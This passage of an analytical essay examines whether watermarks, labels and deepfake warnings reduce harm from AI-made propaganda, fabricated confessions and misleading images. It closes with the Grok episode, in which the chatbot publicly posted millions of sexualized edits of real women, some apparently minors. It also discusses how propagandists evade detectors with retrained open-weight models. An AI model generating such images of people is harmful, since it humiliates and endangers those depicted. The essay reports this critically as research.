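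But the detector would have to test a text against every customer's key. With 100 million keys, a human text of 100 tokens would score 5 standard deviations above average on nearly 600 of them by chance, so the platform would need much more text per match. Such marks would also let the AI company connect anonymous posts to the people who wrote them. Critics like Li Ying, a Chinese dissident targeted by the Data Center Bandwagon operators, have good reason to fear such tracing.

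Open-weight models are the most serious limit. Dawkins and colleagues took the role of a reasonably sophisticated propagandist and generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. They used models from OpenAI and open models from Meta, some of which they trained further on ordinary tweets. This took ten minutes to three hours per model and cost 3 cents to $26.

Detectors that don't use watermarks recognized posts from the original models with up to 99% accuracy under ideal conditions, but their accuracy fell sharply for the retrained models, especially without access to those models. People judging posts from a retrained GPT-4o were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. OpenAI could still watermark that model's text, but nobody could watermark text from a Meta model running on the propagandist's own computer.

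A platform could still pool evidence without a watermark. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a system that runs AI-text detectors on all of a user's tweets and combines the scores with signs of automated behavior. Each score would be weaker evidence if the tweets came from a retrained model.

Chinese operators may already know about this option. OpenAI reported in February that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasizes running Chinese open-weight models on local computers. OpenAI doesn't know why the operators it caught used ChatGPT. If American companies added marks that platforms could read, those operators would have another reason to switch to local models.

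A network's behavior is harder to disguise than the source of its text. Websites in the French network published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and all 70 sites shared the same hosting setup. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists posting times, shared links and copied text among the traces that reveal coordination. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) applies this kind of research to 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts and 495 million posts. X appears to have suspended the accounts connected to Tech and Tariffs without help from OpenAI.

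These methods can also catch accounts that publish no AI text. The X users who complained of a ChatGPT data leak seem to have written or copied their posts without ChatGPT, but they kept reposting the accounts that did use it. On the Malaysian platform, someone requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, and watermarking can't detect those because a view contains no text.

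## What happens when people are told that content is AI-made

So far, how much of each harm would remain if the use of AI were disclosed has been a matter of judgment. Researchers have measured something close to this by showing people the same content with and without a notice that AI made it. Viewers usually don't know when AI made the content they see. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 32.9% of people who saw a deepfake among ordinary videos without a warning noticed something odd, compared with 34.1% of people who saw only authentic videos.

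The effect of telling people that content is AI-made depends heavily on the kind of content. Telling them hardly makes a policy argument less persuasive, but it can remove half or more of the damage from a fabricated confession.

### Policy arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people discount an argument when they learn AI wrote it. The researchers had GPT-4o write messages in favor of four policies on which few people hold strong views, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated the policy again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

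Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Of the people whose message was labeled as AI-made, 94.6% believed the label, as did 89.3% of those whose message was labeled as human-made. Yet the labels did not significantly change people's support, their judgments of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a modest one. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the message's effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. At the lower end of that interval, the label removed a little under a fifth of the message's persuasive effect. But 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message, and only 39% thought a person had. A propagandist who invents a human author wants everyone to believe in that author, so the better comparison is between the AI label and the human one.

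On that comparison, the AI label reduced the message's effect by 1.04 points, or by 1.82 points among people who believed what the researchers told them. The interval for the second estimate runs from −3.74 to 0.10, so concealing the AI could preserve more than a third of the message's effect or make no difference. Older participants, however, did react worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points.

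Most of the effect survived, probably because readers can weigh the reasons for paying student-athletes without knowing who wrote them. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages and described the AI as an expert, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat false evidence from an AI without that endorsement.

This suggests that a good argument about electricity bills in the covert comment campaigns about data centers would have kept most of its persuasive effect if it had been labeled as AI-made. The experiment did not test the campaigns' other source of influence, the impression that thousands of Americans agree.

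### Confessions that never happened

A video of a man admitting to a bribe is evidence against him only if he really said it, so anyone who knows the video is fake should ignore it completely. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used three experiments to test whether people do. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data.

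The first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a one-minute video of an invented local official, John Carter, who appears to be secretly filmed talking in a bar. In the script, published with *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, he admits taking the money and says, laughing, that it is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. The researchers made the deepfake by filming one actor and swapping in another's face. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used an AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, apologizing for eating a burger.

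Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment only, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Control groups watched the real Carter video with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 for "impossible to say", and explained their answer.

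The table counts the people who judged the person guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake video, no warning | not tested | 32 of 37 (86%) | 49 of 56 (88%) |
| Fake video, general warning | not tested | 25 of 40 (63%) | not tested |
| Fake video, specific warning | 40 of 75 (53%) | 16 of 34 (47%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
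| Fake video after a warning, among those who thought it was fake | 28 of 52 (54%) | 21 of 47 (45%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Confession hidden by noise | 12 of 100 (12%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | not tested |
| Real video, no warning | not tested | 35 of 39 (90%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Real video, falsely flagged as fake | not tested | 25 of 38 (66%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |

Clark and Lewandowsky write that most participants relied on the fake even after an explicit warning, but the majority was slim. Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who got the specific warning (53%) relied on the fake, and in the second experiment fewer than half did.

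In the second experiment, the fake raised the average guilt rating from −0.29 to 2.14 when viewers got no warning. With the specific warning, the average was 0.62, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. The figure is about 52% if one instead counts the people who judged Carter guilty because of the video. These estimates are imprecise because only 34 people saw the fake with that warning.

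Most surprisingly, about half of the people who thought the video was fake still used it to judge guilt. Some of them may not have been very sure it was fake, since the researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together. Someone who thinks a confession is only maybe fake has some reason to suspect the man. In the second experiment, the people who thought the video was fake also included some who had read only the general warning.

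A more serious problem is that Carter was invented for the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that putting a fake video inside an invented story may have confused participants about what counted as evidence, though they saw no sign of this in the written explanations. They compare the task to judging a character in a movie, but this weakens their case because people can call a movie villain guilty without being fooled by the movie.

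A larger follow-up has some of the same difficulties. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she had seen a local politician driving the car. The warning went further than Clark and Lewandowsky's by adding that the content was "likely to be false". The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the ratings given by people who saw no video.

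However, the people who saw no video had read a briefing in which nobody accused the politician, so they had little reason to suspect him. Warned viewers who concluded only that someone had accused him, perhaps falsely, would still give a higher rating. Some of the remaining effect may therefore come from ordinary uncertainty about an unsolved crime.

Both sets of experiments suggest that people check a warning against what they see. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, 110 people got the specific warning and judged the deepfake to be fake, but only 40 of them mentioned the warning as a reason. More mentioned the video itself, such as its visual flaws. Spearing and colleagues found that British viewers trusted the false witness more when she had an Indian accent than a British one, possibly because they could hear flaws more easily in a familiar accent. If warnings work partly because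 people notice flaws like these, they may work less well as deepfakes improve.

### Pictures of invented events

In several experiments, labels have reduced belief in misleading images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The posts were real, though some were given clearer captions. A control group saw no label, and everyone else saw one of several labels below the image.

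On average, the labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, but the effect varied with the wording. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, which would move a typical viewer to roughly the 44th percentile of the group that saw no label. A label calling the content manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

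*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) found a similar result among 877 German Instagram users, who judged whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Labels reduced belief in the AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations.

These effects are real but modest for pictures of events that never happened. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study admitted they hadn't noticed the label at first, and some probably distrusted the picture even without the label. The picture also came with a caption, and a viewer who learns that the picture is fake may still believe the caption's claim.

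Evidence is mixed on whether AI labels reduce sharing. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the plain AI label had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post, though the other labels in the first experiment reduced sharing and liking. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, based on two experiments with 11,044 people, reports that AI labels made people less willing to share political news posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, cites two more papers in which labels reduced engagement.

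The findings may disagree because the studies used different kinds of posts. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people share things for entertainment or personal relevance as well as because they believe them. Iran's Lego-style videos spread widely although they were obviously synthetic, and a label would presumably do even less to stop people sharing a joke than to stop them sharing a false news photograph.

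### "AI-made" is not the same as "false"

All of the images in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments were misleading, so the results could not distinguish viewers who recognized misleading content from viewers who distrusted everything with a label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people both true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and others with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in claims with AI images, whether the claims were true or false. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect for true political posts.

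Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that this confusion is inherent in the label, because whether software made something has no bearing on whether it is accurate. A charity might illustrate a true report about a flood with a synthetic picture. Readers told that the picture is synthetic would be right to stop treating it as evidence, but that wouldn't mean the flood didn't happen.

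An AI label can also make people more trusting. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked 433 Chinese readers to rate eight short science posts from 1 (not at all reliable) to 5 (extremely reliable). GPT-4 had written all of them, four accurate and four based on debunked rumors about food and health. Some posts had a red notice at the top stating that they had been "detected as being generated by AI".

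The notice lowered the rating of true posts by 0.21 points and raised the rating of false posts by about 0.71. Readers rated true posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones when there was no notice, but that difference disappeared when the notice was shown. Lin and Zhang had predicted that the notice would raise the rating of true posts and lower the rating of false ones.

They suggest that many Chinese readers think of AI as objective, which gives a false claim some scientific authority, and also as cold, which makes a true explanation less appealing. The data give the first idea some support. On the food posts, the notice helped false claims less among readers with more negative views of AI, although this didn't hold for the posts about disease. The explanation for the true posts seems weaker, since a reader who thinks AI is objective should trust those more too.

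This is one study with eight posts, and its authors know of no earlier study with the same pattern, so it isn't enough to conclude that AI labels generally help misinformation, even in China. But it shows why one can't assume that disclosing AI use makes people suspicious. The scammers who sold a nonexistent cryptocurrency through a chatbot called Gemini were counting on people to trust AI.

### Impressions that outlast a correction

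Confusion between "AI-made" and "false" can't be the whole explanation, because Spearing and colleagues' warning said that the content was likely false and people still used it. The researchers attribute this to the continued influence effect, a well-documented tendency to keep relying on information after it has been corrected. People who learn that the witness was fake no longer know who was driving the car. They may find that uncomfortable and fall back on the only suspect they have heard about. If so, a correction should work better when it also names the real driver, but the experiments did not test this.

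Damage to a reputation may work differently, because viewers can come to like someone less without settling any factual question. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, tested this with deepfakes of real politicians. The experiments involved more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021, according to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

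The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathizing with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Both statements were far out of character, and participants found the videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, probably because opponents already rated them low.

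Reading a fact-check right after the video made some participants even less likely to believe the footage, but did not repair the politician's reputation. A media literacy lesson before the video had almost no effect. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, although a second viewing made it worse among the Americans.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In an experiment with 2,085 people, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage that fake videos did to an innocent politician's reputation, and in some cases eliminated it. The videos suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal, and they did damage whether their makers had used AI or ordinary editing. Text-only fakes did not.

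Both studies found that video can do harm, but they reached different conclusions about whether a correction can undo it. The difference may be due to what the fact-checks corrected. According to Petrova, those in Hameleers and colleagues' study refuted the statements in the videos point by point. Showing that a claim about immigrants is wrong doesn't clear Buma of having made it, whereas a fact-check that clears a politician of taking a bribe removes the reason for disliking him. This is only a guess, and the studies also used different politicians, countries and accusations.

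In a fact-check, journalists can report what really happened, while an AI label only discredits one piece of evidence. The label is therefore probably the weaker remedy when a deepfake harms someone's reputation.

Nearly all of these results come from paid volunteers who judged a stranger or a post in a survey, usually once and within minutes of seeing it. People who see the same deepfake ten times in a week may react differently, as the Americans' second viewing suggests. People may also be harder to fool about a politician they have followed for years than about John Carter. A label in a crowded feed will attract less attention than Spearing and colleagues' warning, which filled the screen for five seconds.

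Survey participants also lost nothing if they wrongly called Carter guilty. The confession experiments therefore don't show that the Arup employee would have had an even chance of paying after learning that the CFO's face was synthetic.

### Fakes without a label

If some AI-generated pictures have labels, viewers may assume that the others are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to look for it. Each participant saw six AI-generated images and six real photographs. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the AI images had one. The labels reduced belief in the images that had them and slightly increased belief in the unlabeled ones. The increase was about a fifth the size of the reduction. Partial labeling had the same kind of effect in the experiments with 11,044 people.

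Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when labels were in use, people became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. A propagandist can exploit this without AI, for example by using an old photograph of a different war. Even a perfect AI detection system would correctly leave that photograph unlabeled.

Labeling some fakes does more good than harm only if it catches enough of them. Suppose, using the German figures, that a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.27 standard deviations and that belief in each unlabeled fake rises by a fifth of that, or 0.054. Average belief in fakes then falls only if more than one in six is labeled. Instagram's labeling rate was slightly below that in Indicator's March audit.

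That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. In the experiment, half of the fakes had labels. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of the effect, since most of the unlabeled images in the experiment were real photographs, which deserve more trust. But a platform that advertises its labels and misses most fakes could do real harm, particularly if it tells users they can rely on the labels.

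### Real recordings dismissed as AI

People sometimes lie by claiming AI use, as the investment clubs that advertised imaginary AI tips did. Someone caught on a genuine recording can do the same by saying that AI made it. Researchers call the advantage that such people gain from the existence of deepfakes the liar's dividend. This deception is the reverse of the cases Aaronson had in mind, because it requires people to believe in AI use that never happened. It gets easier as AI improves, because the excuse becomes more plausible.

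Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a real video was a deepfake. With this false warning, the share who judged Carter guilty from his real confession fell from 90% to 66%. For Amelia Palmer's confession, the share fell only from 83% to 79%. Palmer spoke straight to the camera in a bright kitchen, while Carter was in a bar with imperfect light. That may have made his video easier to doubt, but with about 40 to 60 people in each group, the difference could also be chance.

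A general warning can also help a liar. In the second experiment, it lowered Carter's guilt rating after the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against such warnings altogether. Frequent news about deepfakes might have a similar effect, but they did not test that.

Hameleers and Marquart tested whether the doubt lasts by showing people an accusation that an authentic video was misinformation or disinformation. The second round had 788 participants. The accusation lowered the video's credibility for three days but didn't change people's views on the policy in the video. People found the milder charge of misinformation more credible than that of disinformation. The accusation didn't have to involve AI, so this is indirect evidence about the liar's dividend.

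Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated without being told it was fake. People who believed an image was AI-generated, correctly or not, showed about 10 percentage points less demand for the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. The researchers conclude that the belief drives the behavior, but they could assign only the picture people saw, not what people believed about it, so the result may also reflect people who already distrust an outlet being quicker to assume that its pictures are fake.

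Watermarks do little to counter a false claim that content is AI-made. If a recording has no watermark, the person in it can still claim it was forged with an open-weight model. Germani and Spitale also warn that people could forge a watermark to discredit authentic material. For example, a politician could run an embarrassing photograph through an AI editing tool that marks its output, then present the marked copy as proof that the photograph is fake.

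Signed metadata can directly answer a claim that a real photograph is AI-made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that the C2PA standard is also meant for proving that content is authentic. A camera that supports the standard could sign each photograph when it is taken, using a secret key stored in the camera. If a platform removes the metadata from copies, the photographer can still produce the signed original.

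This makes the interruption test easier to pass than in a phone scam. A dispute over a politician's recorded remarks may go on for days or weeks, and the person who holds the original wants others to check it. But the camera must have had the signing feature before anyone knew the recording would matter, which rules out most recordings that bystanders have already made. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake, so the signature proves only that the camera recorded something, not that the event took place.

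Cameras that sign their footage could create a version of the implied authenticity effect. If news organizations sign all their footage, viewers may start to distrust unsigned recordings, including genuine ones from a witness's old phone.

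## Harassment in the open: sexualized images made by Grok

Labeling an image as AI-generated does little good when nobody mistakes it for a real photo. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began publicly asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. They typically replied to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini," and Grok's own account posted the altered picture where she and her followers could see it.

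According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* (2026), an investigative report had already shown Grok publicly posting sexualized edits of photos in May 2025, and Grok then began refusing similar requests. In late 2025, X built Grok's image editor into the network. This let a stranger take a picture from someone else's post, sexualize it and share the result on X, as Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) explains.

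On December 31 Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and the requests multiplied. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day through January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. One of the largest older forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak.

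### What the estimates count

The best-known figure, about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from Grok's account. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were classified as sexualized. The Center then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period.

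Conger and her colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify which of those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics collected its own sample, mostly from the week before Musk's post. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports an hourly count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

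| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53%, of whom 81% were women |
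| Genevieve Oh | One day of posts in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The Center's estimate used a broad definition of "sexualized." According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the term included photorealistic people in sexual positions, any person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and images of sexual fluids. Musk's bikini picture would meet that definition. The Center did not look at the prompts, so a picture of an invented woman in swimwear would also count.

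Nobody has established how many of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented. It was probably a large share, since AI Forensics found that 95% of mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts. But 3 million is not a count of victims, because one woman may appear in many of the images.

The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count is small, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center also judged age from appearance, which adds uncertainty. AI Forensics reports that 2% of its images showed people who looked under 18, but not all of those people were in minimal attire, so the two figures aren't comparable.

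### Everyone could see that it was AI

Neither the New York Times analysis nor the AI Forensics brief reports whether the pictures had a visible Grok logo. A logo would have been redundant on X, because Grok's name was on the post and the request was public. A logo or watermark would become useful if someone saved the picture and posted it elsewhere.

The Grok case came close to being a real-life version of the disclosure test. The person who asked for the picture, the people who saw it and the woman in it all had good reason to know that AI had made it, and the harm occurred anyway. Aaronson was discussing a text model, and his list of misuses included nothing like this.

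Disclosure may still have prevented some harm. If the same pictures had circulated as leaked photographs, some women would presumably have suffered more, from employers or relatives who thought the pictures were real. We can't tell from this case what share of the possible harm disclosure prevented, but the remaining harm was serious enough for several governments to open investigations within weeks.

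The interruption test was no obstacle either. xAI owned X at the time, so the company that could stop the images was also generating them and needed no detector to know their source. AI Forensics notes that X had told European regulators about its labels for synthetic media that might confuse or deceive people. Those labels addressed a different problem. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item."

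### Why a known fake still hurts

Conger and colleagues report that one woman replied publicly on January 5 to a sexualized picture of herself. She demanded that it be deleted at once and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission," but she didn't complain that anyone would think the picture was real.

Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarizes a lawsuit that the founder of MuslimGirl.com filed in November 2026. She had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts asked Grok for explicit versions, and that Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie, without her hijab, and with a racial slur written on her forehead. The allegations are unproven, but they illustrate how such pictures can do harm even if nobody believes that she posed for them. Strangers could use the pictures to show her, in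 front of her own audience, what they wanted to do to her and that they could do it.

She also alleges that when she reported the pictures, X at first hid them from her but not from anyone else. About ten days later the police advised her to make her account private. That would have protected her by removing her from public conversation, which is what many harassers want. State-linked accounts that harass dissidents often have the same aim.

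The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill the US Senate passed in January 2026, lists these harms in its findings. They include loss of control over one's likeness, fear of being in public, depression, suicidal thoughts, and a "silencing effect" in which victims withdraw from online spaces. The bill also states that "these harms are not mitigated through labels" or other information showing that the picture is fake.

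That answers the disclosure test almost exactly, but a bill's findings are lawmakers' reasons for passing it. They don't separate cases where viewers knew the pictures were fake from cases where viewers thought they were real. Some harms must depend partly on viewers being fooled. The Office of Senator Durbin's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the bill, mentions victims who lost their jobs, and an employer who fires someone over a picture may well believe it. "Not mitigated" is probably too strong for the whole list, though it seems right for loss of control and the fear of being seen.

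The experiments on fabricated confessions don't show how much a label helps victims, because they measured what viewers thought of the person shown. A picture can humiliate a woman even if no viewer thinks less of her. To estimate how much a label helps, researchers would have to ask victims, and compare those whose pictures were clearly labeled with those whose pictures passed as real.

Victims can also remain afraid after the images are gone. In a proposed class action by women who say Grok made sexual deepfakes of them, xAI wanted the plaintiffs to reveal their names. The judge refused, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

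### Whether a label is a legal defense

The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent if the publisher intends or causes psychological, financial or reputational harm. There are exceptions, such as for matters of public concern. When the person shown is a minor, an intent to humiliate or harass is enough. Neither offense requires anyone to mistake the picture for a photograph.

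The definition of a forgery might not cover a picture that is visibly labeled as AI-generated. The picture must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole, and neither the definition nor the list of exceptions mentions labels. A defendant could argue that nobody would mistake a picture with "AI-generated" printed across it for a photograph. A prosecutor could reply that the question is how realistic the body looks. The defendant's argument seems weaker if the notice is beside the post, because the notice isn't part of the picture.

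The law now in force leaves room to argue that labeling an image as fake is a defense. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue, explicitly rules that out. Under the bill, a realistic fake counts as a forgery "regardless of whether a label", accompanying information or the context "states or implies that the visual depiction is not authentic."

The bill would also reach more people. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who knowingly publish such images, but in the Grok case the company's own account posted each picture, and the user only asked for it. The bill covers anyone who knowingly "solicited and received" a forgery without the subject's consent, which fits that user well. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected to assault, stalking or harassment.

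Victims can't yet sue under the DEFIANCE Act. The House has not voted on the bill, and Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol in November to urge a vote, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no express right to sue. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, adds that it is unsettled whether an older federal right to sue over real intimate images applies to forgeries.

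Both the Act and the bill cover only intimate pictures, which broadly means nudity and sexual acts. Many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis. AI Forensics argues that laws limited to sexually explicit content miss much of the harm, and gives the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab as an example. It would be harder to decide where a broader law should stop, since people also make unflattering pictures of politicians for good reasons.

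### When the picture has to pass as real

Blackmail, by contrast, depends at least partly on hiding that AI was used. A woman threatened with a fake nude usually knows that she never posed for it, but the threat can still work if she fears that her family will believe it. If she could show them a watermark in the picture before the blackmailer sent it, the threat would be somewhat weaker. But many people would pay to keep their relatives from seeing such a picture even if the relatives knew it was fake.

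The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes a threat to publish a forged picture whether or not the blackmailer claims it is real. The maximum sentence is 18 months if the picture shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. For threats to publish authentic pictures, the limits are two years and three years.

One fake picture can do both the harm that depends on hiding the use of AI and the harm that does not. Suppose students pass around a fake nude and say that a girl sent it to her boyfriend. Proof that AI made the picture clears her of sending it, which may matter a great deal to her parents and the principal, but her classmates can still laugh at it. Some may also keep believing the story, as people did with fabricated confessions even when they thought the confessions were fake.

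Concealment matters most when someone offers the picture as evidence, for example to an employer or in a custody case. Like the forged email in a colleague's style, the picture loses nearly all its value once the employer or judge knows that AI made it. A court has weeks to look for a mark left by the AI tool and can call experts, though the absence of a mark would prove nothing.

### Whether there is a child to rescue

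Police who find a sexual picture of a child need to know whether a real child is in danger. Trying to identify a child who doesn't exist leaves them less time to help real children. The person who made the picture may not have been trying to mislead the police, but they still don't know where it came from, and a provenance signal could reveal that.

A mark showing that AI was used does not mean that no real child is involved. Engadget describes a case from the Center's sample in which a user had Grok turn a girl's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini. A mark on that picture would be accurate, but the girl is real, and the person who targeted her may know her. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in another case allege that Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children. Investigators would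 therefore want a record that shows whether a picture was wholly generated or edited, and that preferably leads back to the original.

An abuser could also run a genuine photograph through an AI editor so that it picks up a mark. Suppose investigators seize 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are wholly synthetic and 100 show real abuse. Suppose also that 60% of the synthetic pictures carry a mark, as does one real picture that the abuser edited. (All of these numbers are invented.) If investigators begin with the 459 unmarked pictures, about 22% will show real abuse, roughly double the 10% in the whole collection. But they still can't discard the 541 marked pictures, because one of them shows the abuse of a real child.

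A mark showing that a picture was made with AI can help reviewers decide what to look at first, but it is dangerous to stop looking because of one. The mark matters less for punishing whoever published the picture, because under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing an intimate picture of a minor with intent to humiliate carries up to three years in prison whether the picture is real or forged.

Watermarks could also help investigators trace a picture to its source. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and reported suspected images of minors to French authorities and to Point de Contact, a French body that handles such reports. The researchers found these images in Grok conversations, so they didn't need a watermark to connect them to Grok. If a copy later appeared on another website without that context, a watermark could still identify the tool. If the watermark contained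 a number unique to each picture, the company might also be able to identify the account that requested it.

The same number could speed up removal. X already compares uploads with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse material and of intimate images that victims have reported. This finds copies of pictures already on a list, but every picture Grok makes is new. A platform could use a watermark to recognize that a new nude picture came from an AI tool and hold it for review before anyone saw it. The watermark could also help the platform find cropped or altered copies after a victim complains. In both cases the picture already exists, so protection depends on how quickly the platform acts.

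### Blocking, consent and removal

The alternatives to labeling differ in when they act and in what somebody has to know:

| Measure | When it acts | What somebody has to know | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI label | When people see the picture | That AI made it | The harm may not depend on this |
| Blocking at generation | Before the picture exists | That the request is to undress a real person | Users can switch to another tool |
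| Consent rule | Before or after publication | Whether the person shown agreed | Software can't see consent, and some sites ignore the law |
| Removal duty | After publication | That the person shown objects | People have already seen and copied the picture |

Blocking had the clearest effect. Around January 9, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On January 14, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10% by January 13 and 14. AI Forensics credits new safeguards, though the paywall may also have changed who requested images and what they requested.

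The block was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. According to TechSpot, The Verge found that users in Britain could still undress real women with Grok, although X said it was blocking such edits there to comply with the law. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual images, some far more explicit than those on X, but these did not automatically appear under the victim's own posts.

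A company that blocks all such edits doesn't need to find out who has consented. It will refuse a few people who, like Musk, want a bikini picture of themselves, but that seems a minor drawback.

Consent rules are better suited to deciding who is to blame. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. This wording again seems to leave out most bikini pictures. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must build in safeguards such as abuse detection, so the consent rule works partly by requiring companies to block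 these images.

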